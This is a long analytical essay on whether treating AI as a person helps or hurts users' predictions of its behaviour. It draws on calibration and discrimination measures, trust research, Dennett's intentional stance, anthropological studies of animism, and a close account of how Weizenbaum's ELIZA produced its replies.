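# Does Treating AI as a Person Help or Hurt People's Judgement of What It Will Do?

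## What it means to judge an AI accurately

One user thinks of a chatbot as a machine that produces text, another thinks of it as a tool with known strengths, and a third talks to it much as they would to a colleague. These views shape users' predictions about which questions the system will answer correctly, what it will choose when it has options, and whether it will admit to not knowing something. Studies of whether a person-like view improves or worsens these predictions often use the same terms for different measures, so the terms need defining first.

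Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to look after a new snake plant, and it tells them to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. The advice is wrong, since snake plants need little water and indirect light, but nothing in its short, friendly wording shows that. The owner has to guess whether a chatbot is likely to be right about houseplants.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly a single chatbot answer each, either correct or incorrect, about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the incorrect ones 3.63. Trust in the chatbot differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between those who saw correct answers and those who saw incorrect ones. After the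 researchers told participants whether the answer they saw was correct, the difference grew to almost two standard deviations.

In this experiment, people cared a great deal about correctness but could barely detect it. Each participant saw only one answer, which the researchers had written, and a rating of 3.6 is not a probability. The results therefore cannot show whether any one participant could tell good answers from bad, or the separate matter of whether people expected too much of chatbots in general.

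### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident a user is that an AI will do something and how often the AI does it. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases where an AI will succeed from cases where it will fail.

Suppose an AI will complete 82 of a user's 100 tasks correctly, and before each task she estimates an 82% chance of success. Her estimates are perfectly calibrated, but she can't use them to decide which tasks to hand over and which to do herself. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about the confidence that language models assign to their own answers. A model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but zero discriminative power.

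The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, combines both abilities in one number. For each task, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 for success, 0 for failure), square the difference, and average over all *N* tasks:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The user who always says 82% is off by 0.18 on the 82 successes and by 0.82 on the 18 failures. Squaring those errors and averaging them over all 100 cases gives a score of 0.148.

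Now suppose the tasks come in two equal batches. The AI gets 49 of 50 summaries right (98%) but only 33 of 50 obscure facts (66%). A second user has noticed the difference and estimates 98% for the summaries and 66% for the facts. A third has noticed it too but has a low opinion of AI, and estimates 60% and 20%.

| User | Summaries | Obscure facts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
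|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure every time | 82% | 82% | 0 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Sorts the tasks, right level | 98% | 66% | 0 | 0.026 | 0.122 |
| Sorts the tasks, far too low | 60% | 20% | 0.178 | 0.026 | 0.300 |

The score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination term, plus 0.148. The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. The discrimination term is the variance in success rate across the groups of tasks that the user tells apart. The last term, 0.148, is 0.82 × 0.18 and depends only on how often the AI succeeds.

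The third user has the worst score, but she knows where the AI is stronger and the first user does not. She could fix her problem by raising all her estimates, whereas the first user would have to learn something about the AI. A single accuracy score doesn't capture this difference, so many researchers report discrimination separately, as the "area under the curve" or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

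Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both abilities in users. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

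People were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, but I put less weight on that result because the researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only about half of them right.

Participants used to a more reliable chatbot would look overconfident on such a set. The weak discrimination is harder to explain by their past experience. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but the small gap that Warren and colleagues found also suggests that discrimination is weak.

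When a model is poor at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, withholding the wrong ones means losing many correct ones too. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and tells them from the correct ones with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard 52% of its correct ones. A person who screens a chatbot's answers faces the same trade-off, with an AUC nearer 0.6.

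The vocabulary varies between papers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for instance, uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which is called "discrimination" in this report.

### Trust, reliance and prediction

Much of the research on people and AI measures trust rather than either ability, and its concept of trust comes from work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on an AI's output or handing it a task, and trust doesn't always lead to it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

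In Lee and See's account, trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. For example, when the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities. Their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

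Lee and See add two requirements. "Resolution" is how closely trust follows real differences in capability, and is close to discrimination. "Specificity" is whether someone trusts a system for a particular function or at a particular moment, instead of trusting it as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot to shorten an email but not to give a drug dose has functionally specific trust.

People can even rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because they found it socially easier to approach. The kind of trust a study measures also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people followed it, and only modestly.

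Predicting whether an AI will be right is different from deciding when to rely on it without checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. One participant reported trusting it 100% when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. These percentages are reasonable as a description of when to rely on ChatGPT without checking, but they make little sense as predictions, because the same answer is no less likely to be true when a mistake would matter more. A researcher who read them as predictions would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the participant's trust was miscalibrated.

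Reliance is not a simple measure of judgement either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Nor does counting how often they agree with it. If a doctor makes the correct diagnosis and the AI then suggests the same one, their agreement doesn't show whether the doctor can recognise bad advice. Ten of the 22 experiments therefore used a newer measure that focuses on disagreements. It tracks how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people who began with a correct answer kept it when the advice was wrong.

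### Why more trust is not in itself an error

Suppose that a friendlier tone raises a user's confidence in an AI from 70% to 85%. The gap between the user's confidence and the AI's accuracy shrinks from 25 points to 10 if the AI is right 95% of the time, but grows from 10 points to 25 if it is right 60% of the time. An experiment that measured only the rise in trust would get the same result in both cases, so it would not show whether the friendlier tone had helped or harmed the user's judgement. Even when the gap shrinks, the user has not learned which answers to doubt.

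*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports the same reversal in real data. People with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot's first answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. Trusting people can also be better at catching failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored higher on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

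### Four things called "anthropomorphism"

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or human-like understanding, to something that is not human. In practice, researchers use the word for at least four things:

- **Cues built into the system.** Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, gave a health-search chatbot one of two personas, which differed in warmth and formality. A persona is the character a language model presents in conversation, as distinct from the network that produces it.
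- **Descriptions of the system.** A company or a researcher can call the same model a machine, a tool or a companion.
- **Mental states that users attribute to it.** *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that a description can change these, so in that study the description is the cause and the attribution is the effect.
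- **The way users interact with it.** They may thank it, confide in it or argue with it.

These often occur together, but they can also occur separately. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to infer understanding or feeling in a program from its conversational output, is a step from the first to the third. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that people say their watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, yet nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. They describe it as if it had a mind, without believing that it has one or treating it as if it did. With language models these are harder to tell apart, because telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its answers, and someone who does so may simply have noticed that it works.

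### Three stances, and the difference between a person and a human

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic account of how talk of beliefs and goals can help with prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines playing chess against a computer and asks how one might predict its next move.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to predict a computer's chess move this way. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks, such as when we predict that a computer won't reply because it is unplugged.

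Someone taking the design stance predicts what a system will do from what its parts and program are for, assuming they work properly. This kind of prediction fails if the system malfunctions or is too complex. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which a person treats the computer as having goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (the position on the board), works out the most rational move, and predicts that the computer will play it. The method fails when a weakness in the program makes it play badly, or when the human player cannot work out the best move. Dennett argues that the stance is worth adopting when it predicts well, whether or not the machine "really" has beliefs. A person can also switch between stances at will, using one to play against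 the computer and another to repair it.

None of this requires the system to resemble a human. Dennett imagines creatures on another planet, however unlike us, and argues that we could still predict their behaviour from their needs and what they can perceive. He calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to the creatures, not human tastes and weaknesses.

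Treating something as a person means dealing with it as a party to a relationship, which one can address, which may respond, and to which one may owe something. This differs from treating it as a human, which means expecting it to have human traits, such as finding hard what we find hard or being embarrassed when caught out. A company is a person in law, but people don't expect it to get tired. In animist societies, some animals, objects or places are persons with whom people have relationships, whether or not they resemble humans.

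The difference can change a prediction. Suppose a user asks a chatbot without web access which American television station first showed an obscure Canadian reality series. A user who treats it as a human may expect it to say so if it does not know, as an honest friend would. A user who takes the intentional stance has to ask what the system's goal is. Yona and colleagues argue that developers are often unwilling to lose correct answers to avoid errors, and so produce models that prioritise answering. Given that goal, the user should expect a confident guess. The design stance leads to the same prediction. Shanahan describes a language model as generating likely continuations of text, and a plausible station name is a likely continuation whether or not it is correct.

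The mistake here comes from assuming that the AI has a human's goals. Attributing goals to it does no harm in itself, but someone who takes the intentional stance still has to work out which goals the system has. Dennett concedes that a prediction may be poor when one cannot tell what goals and information a system has, and most chatbot users have little to go on except how the chatbot talks.

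## How animist societies decide what counts as a person

Anthropologists owe the word "animism" to the Englishman Edward Tylor, who brought it into the discipline in 1871 as the name of a mistake.

Tylor argued in *Primitive Culture* that early people got the idea of a soul from thinking about the difference between a living body and a dead one, and about the human figures that appear in dreams. *Animism* (Swancutt 2019) quotes one of Tylor's many examples, in which a Zulu man's dead ancestor warns him of danger in a dream. If the ancestor can still walk and talk, some part of him must have outlived his body. People also dream of animals, plants and objects, so Tylor thought early people came to believe that these had souls too, and eventually that the whole cosmos did. He saw animism as an early attempt to explain the world, which science had since overtaken.

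Tylor had only read about the peoples he described, but he knew Victorian spiritualism at first hand and once spent a month in London investigating séances. In *"Animism" Revisited*, Bird-David (1999) argues that he took the spiritualists' idea of a self, a ghost inside a body, attributed it to distant peoples, and then accused them of reading it into everything around them. If Tylor was right, animists should have a general theory about which things have souls, and an anthropologist could learn it by asking them.

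### Which stones are alive

In the 1930s, the American anthropologist Irving Hallowell worked among the Ojibwe (also called Anishinaabe) of the Berens River, near Lake Winnipeg in Canada. Ojibwe grammar has two classes of noun, which Europeans labelled "animate" and "inanimate". People and animals belong to the animate class, but so do the sun, thunder, kettles, pipes, some trees, and stones. In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, Hallowell (1960) recalls asking an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and said, "No! But some are."

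Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwe had no doctrine about the souls of stones. Like him, they didn't see stones in general as alive. But they allowed that a few stones might do something, which he would never have expected of any stone, and they relied on experience to learn which ones.

The old man said that during a ceremony of the Midewiwin, a medicine society, he and others had seen a big round stone roll around the tent behind his father. A man named Ketegas told Hallowell that he could make his own stone move, but he didn't demonstrate it. Hallowell's friend Chief Berens owned a boulder with contours like eyes and a mouth. People said that when his great-grandfather, a leader, tapped it with a new knife, it would open its mouth and he would reach in and take out a bag of medicine. The boulder no longer did this by Hallowell's time.

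A stone could be alive in this sense without being a person. The Ojibwe attributed the rolling stone's movement to the power of the man leading the ceremony, not to any will of its own. Hallowell observes that John Duck, the leader of a similar ceremony, did treat another stone as a person. A white trader had dug it up in his potato patch and sent for Duck, thinking it belonged to Duck's lodge. Duck bent down and asked the stone in a low voice whether it had ever been there. According to Duck, it said no. Hallowell warns against inferring that the Ojibwe thought of stones in general as persons.

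They also argued about evidence, though they accepted kinds that a scientist wouldn't. A boy of about twelve ran out of his tent during a thunderstorm and saw a strange bird lying on the rocks. He was sure it was a Thunder Bird, one of the beings whom the Ojibwe hear in thunder, but it had gone by the time his parents came. The elders doubted him because almost nobody sees a Thunder Bird that way. They changed their minds when a man who had dreamed of one confirmed the boy's description. Dreams counted as experience because people met such beings mainly in dreams. But people did not accept every claim. One of Hallowell's informants did not believe a woman who said that the North Wind was the father of her child.

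Harvey (2017), in *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, thinks that scholars still haven't fully understood Hallowell's famous conversation with the old man. On his reading, any stone might in theory be animate, but the old man had in mind only those that have an active relationship with some humans. Harvey therefore takes personhood to depend on whether a being gives, shares and responds as local manners require. He draws on Kenneth Morrison's work on early encounters in North America, in which the Europeans asked whether the people they met were human, while the Native Americans asked whether the Europeans were persons. The Native Americans had reason to doubt it when newcomers piled up goods and power instead of sharing them.

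Harvey's reading fits John Duck, who asked the stone about its past connection with his lodge. It fits the old man's own story less well, because he was impressed that the stone had moved and that he had seen it happen several times. We can't tell from his four words which reading is right. On either reading, an Ojibwe can't tell whether a stone is alive just by knowing that it is a stone. He has to know what that particular stone has done, or what it has had to do with people.

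### Learning about something by dealing with it

Bird-David found a similar pattern in South India, where she lived in 1978–79 with the Nayaka, a community of fewer than seventy hunter-gatherers in the forests of the Nilgiri region. The Nayaka use the word *devaru* for certain beings whom she calls "superpersons", meaning persons with extra powers. A woman named Devi showed her a stone that stood near the huts and said that it had come towards her while she was digging for roots. Another stone had reportedly jumped into a woman's lap as she rested under a tree. The women had brought both stones home to live with them. The Nayaka regarded the many other stones in the area as ordinary stones.

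Bird-David explains this with what she calls a relational epistemology, which means learning about a thing by interacting with it and watching how it responds. For example, a botanist studying a forest might cut down a strip of trees with machetes, sort the pieces into kinds and carry samples to a herbarium, whereas someone else might "talk with" a tree, by which she means any two-way dealings with it, not only speech. That person notices what the tree does as they act towards it, and over the years learns what changes and what stays the same.

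The Nayaka also know one another this way. They may speak of "Mathen who laughs a lot" or "Mathen who listens attentively", describing how a man behaves with them. In Bird-David's account, personhood follows from such dealings. An elephant becomes a person to the Nayaka through what happens when they meet, not because they decided beforehand that it was one.

Bird-David tells several stories about elephants. A man named Chathen said one morning that an elephant had walked harmlessly between the houses during the night, and that this was how he knew it was devaru. Another man told her that an elephant devaru had looked straight into his eyes as he searched for honey. But Kungan, who had taken Bird-David gathering, heard an elephant and could tell from its sounds that it was alone and dangerous. He turned away and called it just an elephant.

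Chathen called the elephant devaru because it had already passed without hurting anyone, so he was describing the encounter, not predicting how it would go. Kungan did make a prediction, but he based it on his knowledge of how a lone elephant sounds and didn't treat the animal as a person at all.

Another story is even harder to turn into a prediction. An elephant trampled two huts while their owners were away. Several months later, at a gathering where performers in trance speak as devaru, a man asked the devaru whether they were involved. They said they had done it because of an unspecified fault by the Nayaka. On other occasions they complained that the Nayaka had offered less food than in earlier years or had started the gathering late. People can find a fault that small after almost any misfortune, so nobody could have used this explanation to predict which huts were in danger.

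Still, dealing with an animal can teach a person how that animal responds to them in particular, which specimens can't. Bird-David claims only that relational knowledge and the botanist's kind each have strengths and limits. She also says that the Nayaka use other ways of knowing besides the relational one, as Kungan's detour shows.

### Persons who live in a different world

Even someone who is right to treat a being as a person may misunderstand it badly. This is central to the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro's work on what he calls perspectivism, a set of ideas he finds throughout indigenous America. According to his summary in *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation* (2004), perspectivism holds that all kinds of beings have the same kind of soul, and therefore the same concepts. The members of each species see one another as human, with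 human habits and a human way of life. But their bodies differ, and so do the things to which they apply their concepts. Jaguars see manioc beer where humans see blood, and tapirs see a great ceremonial hall where humans see a patch of salty mud beside a river.

Viveiros de Castro insists that the jaguar and the human use the same name for different things, rather than having different views of the same thing. A translator therefore has to discover that the name refers to something different for each of them. The reverse is true of "morning star" and "evening star", where the translator has to discover that both names refer to one object, the planet Venus.

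Viveiros de Castro calls this kind of misunderstanding an equivocation. A man who accepts a jaguar's invitation to drink beer may be right that the jaguar is a person, that it is being hospitable and that it means what it says. Yet he is wrong about what he will be given to drink, because he assumes that "beer" refers to the same thing for both of them. Viveiros de Castro advises keeping the difference in view rather than looking for a better synonym, since on this theory a jaguar and a human are never talking about the same things.

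This adds to Dennett's method of predicting behaviour from goals and beliefs. To predict what the jaguar will do from its desire for beer, one also has to know what it counts as beer, and that means looking at its body and how it lives.

Viveiros de Castro illustrates the difference in outlook with an anecdote from Claude Lévi-Strauss. In the Greater Antilles, some years after Columbus, the Spanish sent commissions to investigate whether the islanders had souls, while the islanders drowned white captives and watched the corpses to see whether they would rot. The Spanish asked about souls because they already took it for granted that the islanders had bodies, as animals do, whereas the islanders tested for bodies because they already took it for granted that the Spanish had souls, as animals and spirits do.

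The French anthropologist Philippe Descola has built this contrast into a general scheme, which Swancutt sets out. He asks whether a society takes humans and other beings to be alike in their inner life and alike in their bodies. In animism the inner life is alike and the bodies differ. In what he calls naturalism, the outlook common in Europe and North America, the bodies are alike, because all of them belong to one physical and evolutionary order, and the inner life differs. (In totemism both are alike, and in analogism neither is.)

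Naturalists and animists would be sure of different things. A naturalist who meets an unfamiliar animal can guess with some confidence what a poison would do to it, but hesitates to say that it bears a grudge. An animist assumes that the animal may have intentions, and wonders what an animal with such a body eats, fears and sees.

These schemes simplify the societies they describe. In perspectivism, the predator's point of view tends to be the human one, but Swancutt, citing Casey High's work, reports that the Waorani of Ecuador often identify with the prey. They regard preying on others as the opposite of living properly together. High suggests this morality may be fairly new and have arisen after missionaries settled among them.

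### Caution, tricks and jokes

Treating something as a person did not make the Ojibwe trust it. Hallowell found that they thought of every person, human or not, as having an inner part that lasts and an outward form that can change, so what looks like a bear may be a sorcerer. His Ojibwe friends often warned him against judging people by appearances. A poor man in rags might have great power, and a pleasant old man might be a sorcerer. One couldn't tell until something happened to reveal it. Hallowell thought this made them cautious and suspicious in all their dealings with others.

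The Ojibwe still found that persons usually behaved as expected. Describing other persons as an Ojibwe might, Hallowell writes that "most of the time their behavior meets my expectations". The Ojibwe expected the sun to rise much as one expects a neighbour to keep to his habits, but they also told a story about two old men who had made it come up and go down again at dawn.

Two encounters with bears show how much the judgement could vary. A hunter named Birchstick fired at a bear from about thirty yards and missed. The bear came straight at him and reared up, and he held it off with the butt of his gun against its chest. He remembered his father's advice that a bear always understands what you tell it, so he told the bear to go away if it wanted to live. It let go of the gun and walked off.

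The other man had been ill for some time and believed that someone had bewitched him. He noticed that a bear kept coming to his camp after dark, which wild animals seldom do. One night he went out and shouted that he knew what it was trying to do and would retaliate in kind, and the bear never returned. Both men spoke to a bear, but the sick man thought he was threatening a human being in a bear's shape. Hallowell says Birchstick would have been as surprised as anyone if his bear had turned into a man.

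Persons also have claims on one another. Ojibwe hunters believed that each species had a "master", a powerful person who controlled whether its animals came to the hunters. A hunter who was cruel to his prey, or who failed to treat the bones properly, could expect to find no more game.

Among Siberian hunters, these relationships also involve trickery. Rane Willerslev, an anthropologist who worked among the Yukaghir, describes them as imitating the animals they hunt while guarding against being deceived themselves. Among the Eveny, another Siberian people, Willerslev and Olga Ulturgasheva found hunters who regard the spirits of game animals as parents to humans. In Swancutt's summary, an animal may give itself up out of pity for a hungry child, so hunters use a child to lure it within range of an adult, who kills it. The hunter then tells the spirit that it came willingly and begs it to do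 no harm. The child takes the meat home on a reindeer that wards off the spirit's revenge.

The Yukaghir, too, are selective about what they count as people. An elderly hunter told Willerslev that animals, trees and rivers are "people like us" because they move, grow and breathe. Stones, skis and food, he said, are alive but are not people. The Yukaghir also make fun of the spirits. After one bear hunt, an old man followed custom by crowing like a raven while he cut out the dead bear's eyes, to keep its spirit from retaliating. His companion called to the bear not to be fooled and told it the name of the man who was blinding it. The old man was shocked for a moment, then burst out laughing. Another time, some hunters bought a plastic doll, fed it fat and blood, and bowed to it as their spirit-master.

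Willerslev reads such episodes as a hint that animists may not take animism very seriously. The hunters' remarks only partly support this. They said they were just having fun, but also that without laughter there would be no luck, which makes the joking part of the hunt. Someone who only heard the old man crow like a raven could not have told how strongly he expected the bear's spirit to come after him.

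### Guthrie's bet

Stewart Guthrie argues in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that people see life where there is none because, when we are unsure whether something is alive, the best policy is to assume it is. He reasons that we lose little if we are wrong and gain a great deal if we are right. He thinks that animals from frogs upwards follow the same policy, and that animism is one result of it.

Suppose that a walker at dusk sees a dark shape that could be a rock or a bear. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which here is a needless detour, and *M* the cost of a miss, which is walking into a bear. If the probability of a bear is *p*, the detour is worth making when

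*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a walker should go round the shape whenever the chance that it is a bear exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A walker who puts the chance at 2% should therefore go round, even though 49 out of 50 such shapes will be rocks. The detour doesn't show what the walker believes. Someone convinced that the shape is a bear makes the same good decision as someone who thinks it is probably a rock, though only the second person's estimate is well calibrated.

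The bet has problems as an account of animism. Bird-David points out that people talk this way most about things they know well, such as plants they grow and cars they love, when they have no doubt what these things are. Scientists who study animal behaviour learn to regard their animals as objects, yet the more they interact with them, the more they come to regard them as persons. She also asks why people would keep cherishing and elaborating a belief after finding out it was mistaken, when even Guthrie's frogs apparently notice their mistakes. The old man's answer about the stones doesn't look like a bet either, because he was in no hurry and assumed that a stone was not alive unless something had shown otherwise.

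The bet also depends on false alarms doing little harm. The Ojibwe feared the windigo, a cannibal giant, and believed that a human being could turn into one. Hallowell heard accounts of people who had killed their closest relatives because they thought those relatives were turning into windigos. Some Waorani have killed shamans they suspected of using jaguar-spirits for witchcraft. If killing an innocent relative is as bad as leaving a real monster alive, then *F* equals *M*, and the threshold rises from 1% to 50%.

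Guthrie's reasoning fits Ojibwe caution about other people better than it fits Ojibwe beliefs about stones. Being wary of a pleasant old man because he might be a sorcerer prepares people for the worst and does little harm. The harm grows when they start to believe the worst as well. Chief Berens once fell ill and could not think why, until he remembered that he had missed one man when passing round a bottle of whisky. He concluded that the man had taken offence and bewitched him, though Hallowell knew of no objective evidence for this.

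### Whether these judgements predict well

Birchstick's bear walked away, but it might have done the same if he had stood still and said nothing. Men who spoke to a bear and were attacked are also less likely to have survived to tell an anthropologist about it. Neither Hallowell nor Bird-David counted how often talking to an animal failed. To find out whether treating animals as persons helps hunters predict them, someone would have to ask hunters what an animal was going to do, record what it did, and compare their accuracy with that of others who knew the animals equally well but did not think of them as persons. Without that comparison, successful predictions may be attributed to animism when they come from a lifetime of experience in the forest.

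The anthropologist Alan Sandstrom came close to this objection in a comment published with Bird-David's paper. He wrote that if the idea of devaru conveys information about the social and natural worlds, she should be able to specify that information. He could not see how a relational epistemology would help anthropologists produce new or better knowledge. Bird-David replied that science is powerful but not the only way of studying everything. Her reply addresses his other complaint, that she was putting religion on a level with science, but it doesn't identify anything the Nayaka can foresee only by their method.

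Hallowell checked one Ojibwe idea against records. The Ojibwe class Thunder Birds with the hawks, and he compared the dates of thunderstorms in the region with those of bird migration. On average there is one day of thunder in April, five in July and one in October. The birds that winter in the south begin to appear in April, and most have gone by the end of October. Someone who thinks summer birds cause thunder will therefore expect it in the right months, as will someone who has only noticed which months it comes in.

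The same habit of looking for a person behind events could also mislead people. In 1940 a severe forest fire broke out at the mouth of the Berens River. None of the Ojibwe there would believe that lightning or an accident had started it, because they thought somebody must have been responsible. The theory that German spies had done it soon became popular, and people began to report seeing strangers in the bush.

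## Why people respond to programs as if they were people

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that answered anyone who typed to it in English. People's responses to it gave the ELIZA effect its name.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains in full how the program of that name worked. The program followed a script, a list of keywords with two kinds of rule attached. A decomposition rule is a pattern that splits a sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from those parts. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out largely by reflecting their own statements back to them.

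In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a young woman tells the program "You are not very aggressive", then adds, after a "but", that she thinks it doesn't want her to notice. The program handled this in four steps:

1. It scanned the sentence from left to right, found the keyword "you", and swapped "you" for "I", which gave "I are not very aggressive".
2. It threw away everything from "but" onwards.
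3. It tried the decomposition rules for "you" in order. The first looks for "I remind you of" and failed. The next looks for "I are" with any words on either side, and it matched, leaving "not very aggressive" as a separate part.
4. It took the first reassembly rule on that pattern's list, "What makes you think I am", and added the separated part.

The program replied, "What makes you think I am not very aggressive". Soon afterwards the woman typed "You are afraid of me", which fitted the same pattern, so the program moved to the next rule on its list and printed "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you". A reader may mistake this change for a therapist trying a new approach.

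Weizenbaum's paper mentions only commas and full stops as places where the program cut a sentence. *Inventing ELIZA* (Berry, Ciston and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original code, found in the MIT archives in 2021, also cuts at "but". That explains why the first reply stopped where it did.

The conversation ends with the woman typing "Bullies", which contained no keyword. The program stored a few earlier sentences containing "my" for such cases, and it used one to print a question about whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. This reply looks like the most perceptive remark in the conversation. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every other reply depended only on the sentence just before it, and that the reader supplied any further continuity.

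Weizenbaum had chosen a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a reason. Weizenbaum thought users would also defend this assumption. A baffling reply might even raise their opinion of the program, because they would invent a deeper purpose to explain it, until their explanations became too strained to believe. A user who takes nonsense for insight would find it harder to tell when the program will fail, because she would miss the evidence in its bad replies.

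### What Weizenbaum saw and what he made of it

The 1966 paper has one sentence about people who mistook the program for a human. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it wasn't one, but he didn't say how many, or how he had tried to convince them. He then suggested two experiments to test the matter rigorously, though the paper gives no results for either. In the first, the experimenter would let people believe that someone in another room was typing the replies, then gradually make the program worse to find out when they stopped believing it. In the second, the experimenter would tell people that they were talking to a machine and ask what the conversation led them to believe about it.

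The famous story about Weizenbaum's secretary first appears in the 1967 paper. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He called this an anecdote and wrote that she of course knew she was talking to a machine.

Nine years later he drew a much harsher conclusion from the same story. In the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine *Computers and People* (1976), he used it to help show that a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He added that when he proposed to record everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts.

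The stories show that people typed private things into the program, but not what they expected it to do with them, so neither story shows a delusion. Someone who keeps a diary doesn't want her employer to read it either, and she doesn't think the diary understands her. Weizenbaum had also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of that role. The replies quickly got worse when users stepped out of it. So some of the behaviour that later made users look deceived came from following his instructions.

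His other complaint in 1976 is better evidence of error, because it concerns a false belief about what a program can do. Many people, including well-educated ones, took ELIZA as proof that computers could now understand language in general.

Weizenbaum argued that people make such mistakes because most of them know nothing about how computers work, so they can explain a computer's intellectual feats only by analogy with their own thinking. This leads them to overestimate the program, because a person who could talk as ELIZA did would have other abilities too. Someone who asks a relevant question about your mother, for example, has probably followed what you said and will remember some of it, whereas ELIZA asked such questions because a word had matched one of its keywords. If Weizenbaum is right, people should overestimate a program most on the abilities that, in humans, accompany the ones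 it displays.

Historians have since shown that ELIZA was more than a toy therapist. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes getting the recovered code to run again on an emulated IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum wrote it for. Berry and colleagues count at least five versions and several scripts besides DOCTOR, including one for teaching mathematics. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on human-machine conversation and the mental processes of interpretation and misinterpretation, and never meant to build a chatbot.

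A later version of ELIZA showed users its assumptions and failures. In an example from Weizenbaum's 1967 paper, a user asks for the area of a ball. The program prints that it could assume a ball is a circle, and prompts the user to say whether to go on. The user types "no", and the program offers a sphere instead. When it could not match a sentence, it printed "I didn't understand you". DOCTOR kept the conversation going by concealing such failures. This difference matters for the ELIZA effect because DOCTOR's users had much less chance to learn its limits.

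### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon at Stanford University used experiments rather than anecdotes to study how people respond to computers. They and their colleagues argued that people apply human social rules to computers, an idea known as "computers are social actors".

*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) summarises a typical experiment. Participants worked with a computer, then rated its performance on that same computer, on a different one in a separate room, or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it higher ratings, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work when the colleague asks. Courtesy towards the programmers can't easily explain this, because a harsh rating would offend them just as much wherever it was given.

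In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people respond this way automatically. They proposed that a computer that uses words and takes turns triggers habits people learned with other people, which they follow without asking whether the habits apply. Nass and Moon rejected the idea that participants believed the computer was a person, because participants consistently denied it and thought treating a computer as one would be inappropriate.

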